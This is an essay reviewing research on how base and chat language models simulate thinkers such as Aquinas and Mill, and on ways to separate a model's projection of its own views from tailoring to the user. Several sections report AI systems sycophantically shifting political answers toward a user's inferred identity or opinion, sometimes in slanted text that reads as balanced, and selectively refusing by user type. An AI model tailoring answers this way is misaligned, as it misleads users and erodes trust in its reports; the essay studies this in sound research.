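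The groups were about three times as far apart in the chat models as in the base models. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that chat training makes rivals agree by drawing every character toward the Assistant's views, which should have brought the groups closer together.

Repetition may account for much of the exaggeration, as temperature 0 may have done with the simulated philosophers. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour a tax. Suppose also that chat training squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes common answers more common. The share of simulated Democrats in favour becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, and the share of simulated Republicans becomes 31%. The difference nearly doubles, from 20 points to 38, although neither group has moved toward the Assistant or away from it.

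The same rule can also shrink a difference. If the real shares were 90% and 80%, squaring would turn them into 99% and 94%, and the gap would fall from 10 points to 5. Lost variety can look like caricature when two groups are on opposite sides of a question and like convergence when they are on the same side. A list of questions for simulated thinkers should include some on which the groups take opposite sides and some on which they take the same side.

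The base models' ratio of about 0.7 also needs careful interpretation, because a base model that ignored the stated group in 30% of its replies and answered like the general public instead would produce exactly that ratio. Chance, by contrast, makes groups look further apart than the model puts them. Two sets of 80 replies drawn from the same even distribution over four options differ by about 0.11 on average. The true compression in the base models may therefore be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

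These distances can't show whether the groups moved toward the model's own lean, but the errors for each group provide weak evidence. In the Qwen base model, errors were about the same for the very liberal (0.27) and the very conservative (0.28), but in the chat version they were 0.40 and 0.60. The two Olmo pairs show the same pattern more weakly. Chat training seems to have made conservatives harder to simulate, either because the model shifted their simulated answers to the left or because it made those answers stereotypical. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the models' default leans. The prompt for the general public doesn't reveal them, because it asked the chat models to reflect "the full range of American opinion" rather than answer as themselves.

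Grief-Albert and colleagues also had the models predict what percentage of each group would choose each option. They call this estimation, and they call answering as one person at a time emulation. Chat models were usually the better estimators. The large Olmo chat model had an average error of 0.19 when estimating and 0.43 when emulating. It estimated Republicans' views fairly well but did not apply that information when answering as a Republican.

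If a model simulating Aquinas gives the wrong answer, asking it in a separate conversation what Aquinas believed would show whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

Repeated answers matter less when a model simulates a single thinker than when it simulates a group. Americans disagree about taxes, so 100 similar replies misrepresent them. Mill had one view of the death penalty in 1868, so a model that gave that view 100 times would be accurate. Repetition does harm the simulation of a school such as the utilitarians, who disagreed with one another.

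### When chat training helps

A larger comparison, *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), found that chat training often improves simulation. It combined 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and tested how well models predict the distribution of a group's answers. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming the answers are evenly spread.

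For 13 pairs of models, they subtracted the base model's score from the chat model's. They then sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub> / log K

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who chose answer k, and K is the number of options. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly. Chat training added up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. With two options, 0.8 means a split of roughly 76 to 24.

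Hu and colleagues also divided the average effect of chat training into two parts. The training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because chat models follow instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by making predictions less varied.

The comparison is seriously confounded, however, because the researchers used different methods for the two types of model. For base models, they read off the probability of each option's letter. For chat models, they asked for percentages, because that method worked better. The base models were therefore emulating and the chat models estimating, which is what each type did best in *Emulate or Estimate?*. The results are a fair guide to what each type can achieve with a suitable method, but they don't isolate the effect of chat training on a character's answers.

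The benchmark gives some reason for concern about simulations of religious thinkers. Five chat models predicted the answers of specific groups less well than those of whole populations. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points, compared with 5.0 for political affiliation or ideology and 1.2 for gender. These losses are larger than usual because Hu and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which the groups differed. They also didn't make this comparison with base models, so chat training may not be the cause. Still, researchers should expect larger errors when simulating Aquinas or Maritain than when simulating Mill, even if the model doesn't project its own views onto them.

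### How much variety is lost

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven base models with their chat versions on a different task, writing a person's next message in a real conversation. The base models' messages were more varied and more like real ones. On a measure of how much two sets of texts overlap, where 1 means they are indistinguishable, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and chat models scored well below that.

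One of their tests shows how a chat model turns a description into a caricature. Each simulated traveller had a list of private preferences, such as outdoor seating, and had to plan a trip with an assistant. When the assistant opened by asking how the traveller was, the real person and the base model replied that they were fine. The chat model said it was good and immediately asked for outdoor seating. Across the models, chat versions expressed about three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did. A simulated Kant would be making the same mistake if it brought up the categorical imperative when a student said hello.

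The amount of variety lost depends heavily on the developer's training method. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models each factual question ten times and counted how often all ten answers had essentially the same meaning. This happened on 1.0% of questions with the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% with its chat version, but on 5.5% with a small Llama chat model and 1.0% with a Mistral one.

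Liu also tested one model at successive stages of training. The share of questions with a single answer was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example dialogues, and 4.0% after direct preference optimization. In another model that went through similar stages, the final figure was 0.5%. Liu's questions were factual, and a model's answers may well vary more or less on moral questions. Two of the three pairs in *Emulate or Estimate?* come from one family and the third is a Qwen pair, so its results may not hold for models from other developers.

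### An assistant playing Aquinas, or less randomness

Grief-Albert and colleagues, drawing on Marks and colleagues' account of chat training, suggest that a chat model asked to play a Democrat is playing the Assistant, who is playing a Democrat. A base model has no such intermediate character. On this view, a chat model's Aquinas is the Assistant's impression of Aquinas, which would explain why every attempt comes out much the same.

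This proposal doesn't necessarily predict convergence. An actor impersonating a stern friar may exaggerate the sternness. The simulated Aquinas would move toward the model's default moral views only if the Assistant's own opinions influenced the performance. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

The best evidence that the Assistant stays present when models role-play comes from their internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The difference between the model's average as itself and its average across all the roles gives a direction they call the Assistant axis. The Assistant sits near one end, close to reviewers and consultants, while bards, hermits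 and ghosts are at the other end.

Models often took on the nearby roles without giving up the Assistant's identity. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues shifted its internal activity away from the Assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo. A larger shift made the models theatrical or mystical, which limits how far this method can go.

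Pushing the model in the other direction, toward the Assistant, changed what its characters recommended. A character who promoted violence for environmental causes had suggested vandalism, but after the push it suggested boycotts and reporting the business to regulators. Another character, an author who wanted to subjugate women, began recommending education and training for them. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Projection onto a simulated thinker would look similar, although the study concerned harmful requests and the researchers produced the shift artificially.

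The axis also exists in base models. Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often, and mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose much less often. If the same direction is active when a chat model plays Aquinas, it could weaken his religious purpose, which is the most important part of him to capture.

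The simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that chat training makes a model less random. Hu and colleagues explain why it might. A base model is penalized heavily in training if it gives almost no probability to something that people do write, so it learns to cover the whole range of what people write. Later training rewards good answers, and a model can score well by producing one of them every time.

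The two explanations sometimes predict different answers. For example, a base model simulating Aquinas might call a practice wrong in 70% of replies and permissible in 30%, while the chat model leans by default toward calling it permissible.

- If chat training only squares and rescales the probabilities, the chat model's Aquinas will say "wrong" 84% of the time.
- If the Assistant gives a stereotyped impression of him, the figure will also rise, perhaps to nearly 100%.
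- If the Assistant's views leak into the performance, it will fall below 70%.

A fall would be strong evidence against reduced randomness as the explanation, because making a model less random can't turn its less common answer into the more common one. A rise would be consistent with both explanations.

Another test is to raise the temperature, which makes the replies more random. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales, so it would exactly undo the squaring in this example. Raising the temperature is less effective on real models. On one chat model, Liu found that all ten answers agreed on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, on 40% at 1.0 and still on 38% at 1.5. Chat training must therefore do more than sharpen the distribution in a way that temperature could reverse. It may remove some positions almost entirely, so that a higher temperature changes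 the wording but not the verdict. That could happen whether or not the model simulates the thinker through an Assistant character.

With an open model, an experimenter could test the Assistant explanation directly. They could record where each of Aquinas's answers falls on the Assistant axis and check whether the answers nearest the Assistant are pulled most strongly toward the default. If the explanation is right, a small push away from the Assistant should reduce the pull. Because any disturbance might change the answers, the experimenter could also push by the same amount in a random direction for comparison.

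### Making the comparison fair

A base model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so the prompt has to be the beginning of a text that the thinker's answer would naturally continue. Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the opening of an interview. To simulate a Democrat, they had the interviewer ask about politics, the participant say "I am a Democrat", and the interviewer then ask the survey question. Kang and colleagues found that a short sample of a person's own dialogue can also establish who is speaking. For Mill, the prompt could be an interview that quotes a paragraph from one of his letters on an unrelated subject.

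The interview format could change the answers, because people speak differently in interviews and in treatises. The experimenter should therefore give the chat model the same interview to continue as the base model, as well as an ordinary persona prompt. If the chat model's answers as Mill differ between the two formats, part of any difference between base and chat models comes from the prompt.

Both models should answer the same number of times, at the same temperature and at a similar length. A temperature of 1 is a sensible starting point because it leaves each model's probabilities unchanged. Results at other settings should be reported separately. Reading probabilities from one model and asking the other for percentages, as in SimBench, would spoil the comparison.

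Base models also go off topic. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the judging model could match only 79% to 87% of their replies to an answer. Discarding the rest is reasonable if they are spread evenly across thinkers and questions, but they may not be. If a base model goes off topic in 40% of its replies as Aquinas and 10% as Bentham, the remaining Aquinas replies may be the easy, familiar ones. A study should report the share of unusable replies for each thinker and question, and check whether the result holds when it counts them as "cannot be determined".

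Kang and colleagues propose a remedy they call a tandem model, in which the base model writes several candidate replies and a chat model picks one without rewriting it. In their tests, this kept nearly all of the base model's variety. When used to measure projection, however, a chat model picking the most suitable reply for Aquinas may pick the one closest to its own view. It would be safer to have the chat model reject only replies that are off the subject or incoherent, and then to draw one at random from the rest.

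The two models also need to know the thinker about equally well. An experimenter can check this by asking both models the questions that the thinker answered in writing.

A base model has no Assistant and therefore no default lean in the sense used here, so the experimenter should score both models against the chat model's lean. In the regression from the section on scoring, c measures how closely the answers follow that lean. If c were 0.1 for the base model and 0.4 for the chat model, chat training would account for about 0.3 of the chat model's 0.4. The remaining 0.1 would come from something the two models share, most likely their training text. Olmo's and Qwen's training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so it probably includes many replies written by earlier chatbots. Even a base model may therefore have picked up some of the Assistant's opinions.

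The biggest practical obstacle is that developers don't release the base versions of their strongest models. Grief-Albert and colleagues could test Claude Opus 4.6 only as an estimator, where it did better than all six smaller models. They don't know whether the difference between base and chat models persists at that scale. An outside researcher who wants to know why Claude's simulation of Aquinas sounds like Claude has to study smaller open models and assume the cause is the same, or persuade Anthropic to run the comparison.

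### Models that stop in 1914

A modern base model is trained on modern books, so if its simulation of Mill drifts toward present-day views, the cause could be presentism rather than assistant training. Using a model trained only on old texts rules out presentism.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* describes one such model, GPT-1914, trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It has 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), about a fortieth as many as the larger Olmo model. Training took 90 hours and would have cost about $1,440 on rented computers.

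The researchers had GPT-1914 and GPT-4o continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, then had another model guess when each continuation was written. The guesses clustered in the early twentieth century for GPT-1914, as they did for genuine text, but in the twenty-first for GPT-4o, even after it had seen 20 examples of period prose. In further tests, modern models asked to answer questions as people of 1914 sometimes added remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Kang and colleagues likewise report that models struggle to "unknow" what a character could not have known. GPT-1914 avoids this problem when simulating people of 1914 because it has no knowledge of later events.

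Training a modern model further on old texts is a cheaper but only partial solution. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained on about 200 period passages wrote answers in a convincing period style. Experts asked to pick the genuine answer from four options chose the real passage 56% of the time and the retrained model's answer 30% of the time. The old style may also hide modern opinions, making projection harder for readers to notice.

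GPT-1914 cannot have learned any value that arose after 1914, but it has learned the values of its own period. Its simulation of Aquinas would reflect Edwardian values, from more than 600 years after his death. It is far better suited to simulating Sidgwick, who died in 1900. The model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875 would be a closer fit for Mill, who died in 1873.

GPT-1914 also has no information about embryo research or phone records. An experimenter could describe them in the language of the time, but the model writes much less coherently than a modern one and probably couldn't reason from a fact sheet. The useful questions for it are about controversies from before 1914, such as the death penalty, divorce, experiments on live animals and votes for women.

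An experimenter could compare how GPT-1914, a modern base model and a modern chat model answer those questions as Mill. If GPT-1914 and the base model agree and the chat model differs, assistant training is the likely cause. If both modern models differ from GPT-1914 in the same direction, modern training text is the more likely cause. The difference in size between GPT-1914 and the modern models could produce a similar result, because a small model may know less about Mill. Training a second model of GPT-1914's size on modern books would control for that, and a university department could afford the $1,440 cost.

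Training GPT-1914 to hold a conversation would bring back some of the problem. It would need example dialogues, and no real ones exist between a modern questioner and someone from 1914. Whoever wrote the examples would have to decide how a person from 1914 would answer a modern question, and a chat model asked to write them might give its own view. For now it is safer to leave GPT-1914 as a base model and have it continue an essay or a letter.

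## Separating convergence from tailoring to the user

When a progressive student asks a simulated Aquinas about embryo research and gets a progressive answer, the model may have moved Aquinas toward its own default views or toward the student's. If the default views are also progressive, both explanations predict the same answer. They predict different answers for a conservative student, because only tailoring would make Aquinas more conservative.

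If each student in a class questions a simulated Aquinas, comparing notes would reveal tailoring, because each student's Aquinas would partly agree with that student. The students would find nothing odd if the error were projection, since they would all get the same distorted Aquinas.

### Three users for every thinker

An experimenter can separate convergence from tailoring by having every simulated thinker answer every question for a neutral, a progressive and a conservative user, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The table continues the invented example from the section on scoring, in which experts place thinker A at +2 and thinker B at −2, and the model's default lean is +1. On this question, the permissive answer is also the progressive one.

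| User | A | B | Average | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +1.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Progressive | +1.9 | +0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Conservative | +1.3 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| (Expert labels) | +2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The average differs by 0.9 between the progressive and the conservative user. The real thinkers' views don't depend on who is asking, so the whole difference is tailoring. Measuring it doesn't require expert labels.

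Even for the conservative user, the average is 0.2 above the experts'. Tailoring to a conservative would lower the answers, so something else must be raising them. A pull toward the default would raise them, but compression wouldn't, because it would leave the average at 0. A general habit of calling things permissible could also raise them, and we could test for that with questions where the default leans the other way.

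The conservative user gets the most accurate average, but only because two errors partly cancel. If the people checking a simulation all shared one political outlook, they could easily rate it too highly or too harshly.

Other combinations of causes would give different averages. In this table, tailoring moves the answers by 0.45 in either direction.

| Explanation | Neutral user | Progressive user | Conservative user |
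|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the default only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tailoring only | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Tailoring only, but the model assumes the neutral user is progressive | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Pull and tailoring (the example above) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the third case, a researcher who tested only a neutral user would find a shift of 0.45 toward the default lean and mistake it for projection. The example may contain a little of this error, because the neutral user's average is 0.15 above 0.65, the midpoint of the progressive and conservative averages. But the scale's upper limit could also explain the difference, because A is at +1.8 for the neutral user and can rise by only 0.2.

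With many questions, the experimenter can add a term for the user to the regression, coded +1 for a progressive, 0 for a neutral user and −1 for a conservative. Its coefficient in the example would be 0.45. The sign has to follow the answer the user would favour, so it flips on questions where progressives are the stricter side. On some questions, such as killing a patient for organs, neither side has an obvious position, so the user has to state an opinion on the question itself.

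The model should also answer as itself for each user. If a conservative user lowers the model's own answer by 0.6 and its answer as Aquinas by the same amount, then playing Aquinas did not reduce tailoring.

### Identity and opinion

Users can reveal who they are ("I am a conservative") or what they think ("I believe this research is wrong"), and a model may respond to only one of these. To separate the two effects, the user's identity can be conservative, progressive or unstated, and their opinion of the research can be favourable, unfavourable or unstated. This gives nine kinds of user, including a conservative who favours the research and a progressive who opposes it. If each kind of user put 20 questions to eight simulated thinkers and to the model as itself, the test would take 1,620 conversations before any repeats.

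The closest existing experiment to this design is *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, from August 2026. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each came with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air quality rules led to 22% more investment projects in renewable energy and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers.

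The researchers asked 13 chat models to comment on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with an identity, with an opinion, or with both. The identity was a description of one of the Pew Research Center's nine political types of Americans, which range from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The opinion was a first-person statement for one side, with no hint of the speaker's background. Three judging models scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers measured how far the score moved from that of the comment written with no user information.

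The user's identity alone shifted all 13 models toward the position that such a person would be expected to hold. Most models also shifted toward an opinion the user stated, but the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). The table shows the difference between responses to right-wing and left-wing users for three of the models.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
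|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative score means it moved away from the user's stated opinion. A test using only stated opinions would have found no tailoring in Kimi, although the model was among those most affected by the user's identity. Thirteen models are too few to establish the exact order, but the result is a good reason to test both opinion and identity in a study of simulated thinkers.

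When users revealed both their identity and their opinion, the effects were not additive. The average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the sum of the two separate shifts was between 6.6 and 10.5. Identity sometimes had a larger effect than opinion. When a user described as a Committed Conservative gave a left-wing opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right.

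A more extreme political label doesn't always have a larger effect. Six of the models moved less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the furthest right of the nine types, than for Committed Conservatives. These models tended to write about Faith and Flag Conservatives from the outside, noting for instance that a text was aimed at them. Experimenters may therefore get a clearer effect with an ordinary conservative than with an extreme one.

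Tailoring to identity was also harder to see in the text. The judges found that 18% of comments treated one position as the only defensible one when no user information was given, compared with 30% when the user's identity was given and 38% when the user's opinion was. The shares that left out one side's facts were 9%, 20% and 28%, in the same order. A student who mentions being Catholic but says nothing about embryos might get a slanted answer that reads as balanced.

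The opinion statements in this experiment also included arguments based on facts from the news item, so some of the shift may be persuasion. That is harmless in a comment on the news, but it makes tailoring harder to identify in simulated thinkers, because the reflective version of Aquinas is supposed to respond to good arguments. To test for tailoring, the user should state an opinion in one sentence and give no reasons.

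### When the model is playing someone

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on five of the models, with each model playing a political character: Outsider Left, Stressed Sideliner (a centrist type) or Faith and Flag Conservative. The character accounted for 11% to 25% of the variance in the models' positions, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 15% for the user's identity and 5% to 7% for the user's opinion. The character changed the position a model started from, but users then moved the model about as far as they had without one. Whether a model was playing a character accounted for at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user moved it.

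If simulated thinkers work the same way, a conservative user would lower Aquinas's and Bentham's answers by similar amounts. The gap between them would hardly change, so tailoring would seldom be mistaken for a shrinking gap, but it could easily be mistaken for a shift of the average toward the default lean, which is the main sign of projection. A persona prompt would not protect against tailoring, however well it captured the thinker. In the invented example, the user moves B by 1.2 and A by 0.6. Real data like that would mean either that A's answers had reached the end of the scale or that the pattern doesn't hold for simulated thinkers.

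There are good reasons to think it might not. The characters were types of American, each described in a short profile that doesn't settle what position, say, a "Stressed Sideliner" should take on air quality. A model has been trained on thousands of sentences by and about Aquinas, which could keep its answers as Aquinas from shifting. That might work on the death penalty, which he wrote about, but not on embryo research. The models were also writing commentary on the news for a user, which is a different task from answering a moral question in someone else's voice.

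If half the answers had come from models playing a character and half from models without one, the 1.3% would correspond to a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations in the size of the shift. That is small, but it could matter in a study measuring a pull of similar size.

A character's temperament may affect how readily it agrees with the user more than its politics does. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open models play characters of varying agreeableness and found that the more agreeable characters generally endorsed the user's opinions more readily, though the strength of the effect varied widely between models. A prompt that describes Mill as courteous and Nietzsche as scornful could therefore make the simulated Mill give way to users more than the simulated Nietzsche. This is a good reason to leave personality out of the thinkers' descriptions.

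### An audit with targets set in advance

In most conversations, users reveal themselves gradually. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, published in September 2026, imitates this more closely than a one-line label describing the user does. The political scientist Joan Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. In most of them, the user spent seven messages making small talk and giving a randomly assigned view, then asked the system for its position and twice pressed for a direct answer. In a comparison group, the user asked for the system's position straight away.

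Timoneda registered the target answers before collecting any data. On a scale from 0 to 10, the target was 4 to 6 for abortion and Catalan independence. It was 10 for climate change and Nazism, which meant accepting the scientific consensus on the first and condemning the second outright. Pizza had no target. In a study of thinkers, the expert labels would serve as the targets.

On an abortion scale where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing, 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Only 4.82 is inside the target range. An auditor who posed as a strong conservative would have found GPT-5.5 neutral, because tailoring had offset its default lean.

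The other systems mostly declined to take a position, and some declined more often for certain users. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma refused all 900 times. DeepSeek answered only about a quarter of the time, but when it did, the group averages ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 depending on the user's views. If refusals had been scored as 5, DeepSeek would have looked moderate. A simulated Aquinas could likewise tell progressives that his writings don't settle a question but give conservatives a firm answer. Studies therefore need to report the share of "cannot be determined" answers separately for each kind of user.

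All six systems tailored their answers about pizza. On climate change, four of them gave strong sceptics and strong believers nearly the same answer, and all six condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with it. Grok 4.3 was the main exception on climate, averaging 6.78 for strong sceptics and 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing. Evidently, the systems can adapt to users on almost anything, but training or added rules limit this on some topics.

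A study of thinkers could therefore include a trivial question, such as whether Mill would have enjoyed pineapple on pizza, to check whether the model's answers respond to the user's preferences at all. It should also compare tailoring on questions the thinker answered in writing with tailoring on new ones, because a well-known passage may keep an answer from changing, as scientific evidence does.

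Tailoring began before the user asked anything. On abortion, DeepSeek's and Mistral's replies moved closer to the user's views with each message, and the shift was about three times as large after the user's fourth statement of those views as after the first. Studies that ask one question per conversation will probably underestimate the tailoring in a student's half-hour conversation with a simulated thinker.

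The results also become outdated quickly. Grok 3 answered few questions about abortion but tailored those answers to both liberals and conservatives, whereas Grok 4.3 tailored its answers mainly to conservatives. With refusals counted as 5, their averages were 5.10 and 4.72, so a study of averages alone would have missed most of the change.

### Who is the neutral user?

The crossed design needs a user about whom the model assumes nothing, but such a user may not exist. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models to describe the person behind an unsigned survey question. Researchers, pollsters or academics made up 94% of the descriptions, often because the question was multiple choice.

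They then asked the same models 500 questions that divide Americans by party, with and without a sentence stating the user's politics. Without one, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. Opening with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" cut this to between 14% and 43%. The equivalent sentence for a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%. The conservative sentence moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive one.

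Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that the models already assumed a progressive user. They also note that the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the sentence moved every model to roughly the same position for any reason, the models that started further left would move further. For example, a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one.

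The effect isn't always lopsided, either. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 moved nearly as much for strong liberals (1.6 points) as for strong conservatives (2.0 points).

A smaller test by Törnberg and Schimmel better shows how much the models' guess about the user matters. On the 30 most partisan questions, they replaced the unidentified user with an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. The student made almost no difference. The ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers to the right, but only about 7% as far as the conservative Republican did. If the models leaned left mainly because they took the user for an academic, the retiree should have had a much larger effect. The guess therefore probably explains only a small part of the default lean, unless the models assume that retirees and academics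 want the same answers.

A study of simulated thinkers could run its prompts with each of these three people as the user, and again with an unidentified user, and report how much the answers vary. It could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which answer the user would prefer.

Simulated thinkers add a problem that political surveys don't have, because the user's choice of thinker hints at the user's own views. A model might infer that someone who wants to talk to Aquinas is Catholic and that someone who wants to talk to Marx is a socialist. If it then tailored its answers to those presumed views, the rivals' answers would differ more, which would hide some of the convergence. Describing the same user, such as a retiree, to both simulated thinkers should reduce this effect. If the gap between Aquinas's and Marx's answers then shrinks, tailoring was probably inflating it.

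When a prompt describes the user and also asks the model to answer as Aquinas, a sentence that begins "As a conservative" could refer to either the user or Aquinas. Writing "I am a conservative" as a separate sentence after the instruction to answer as Aquinas is clearer. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, makes a similar distinction by using "You are" for the model's role and "I am" for the user's identity.

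### Identity in the wording

The wording of a question can reveal a user's politics even if the user says nothing else. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Reversals were more common when the models had to choose from a list of options than when they wrote freely.

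A model's stance can move toward the position that the user's language suggests, which has been called ideological mimicry. But a loaded term also describes its subject differently, so a model might respond to the description without guessing anything about the user. Either way, the wording can distort a simulated thinker's answer. "Research that destroys embryos" and "research on embryos left over from fertility treatment" may refer to the same experiments, but each sounds like one side of the debate. Using the thinker's own vocabulary doesn't solve the problem, because someone who asks a simulated Aquinas about "usury" instead of "charging interest" already sounds opposed to it.

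The experimenter can write two versions of each question, one in each side's terms, and have every kind of user ask both. If the wording changes the simulated Aquinas's answers as much as the user's stated identity does, a question about "destroying embryos" isn't a neutral baseline, even when the user states no identity.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of the user. Calling the user liberal instead of conservative moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, while race, gender, age and education had little effect. So in a study of thinkers, the invented users' politics matters far more than their other details. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and failed more often when the user was conservative.

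### Memory and long conversations

Researchers can introduce tailoring by accident if they use a chatbot that remembers its users. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through its memory feature or through custom instructions, a settings page where users describe themselves. They then asked about other subjects in new chats. When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and secure borders with a Republican's custom instructions, and universal education and action on climate change with a Democrat's.

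The answers from a blank account shared slightly more vocabulary with the Democrat's answers (31–32%) than with the Republican's (25–26%). With only eight questions, mostly asked once, the difference could be due to chance. The two memories also differed in more than politics, since ChatGPT argued against the Republican's views on vaccination and diversity programmes and stored those views only after the researchers told it to remember them.

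A philosopher who tests a simulated Aquinas from a personal account may get one adapted to years of their own questions. Researchers should use the developer's programming interface, or a new account with memory and custom instructions turned off. Those who want to know what students see can run the test again with memory on and treat the stored profile as another kind of user.

The best evidence on real chat histories comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Jain, Park and colleagues (2026). They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then gave the histories to several models before asking for new answers. In one test, the models gave advice on ten situations in which users of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted how often the advice failed to suggest any wrongdoing by that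 person.

| Model | No history | Change with the full history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A memory profile, which condensed the history into a summary of the user, had a much larger effect on these models than the full history. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have mattered more than the information. On Llama 4 Scout, however, the full history had the larger effect, and neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

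In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference on average. The explanations came closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views from the history. This fits the other evidence that models tailor their answers to what they infer about the user, so a long chat about cooking should have little effect on the position a model gives Aquinas on embryos.

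A long conversation may make the simulation more agreeable even if it reveals nothing about the user. When Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated conversations that contained no information about the user, the share of uncritical advice rose by 15 points on Llama 4 Scout and 9 points on Gemini. Tests of simulated thinkers in long conversations therefore need a control conversation of the same length on an impersonal topic. If a simulated Aquinas softens his views as much after forty messages about train timetables as after forty messages from a progressive student, the length of the conversation is a more likely cause than tailoring to the user.
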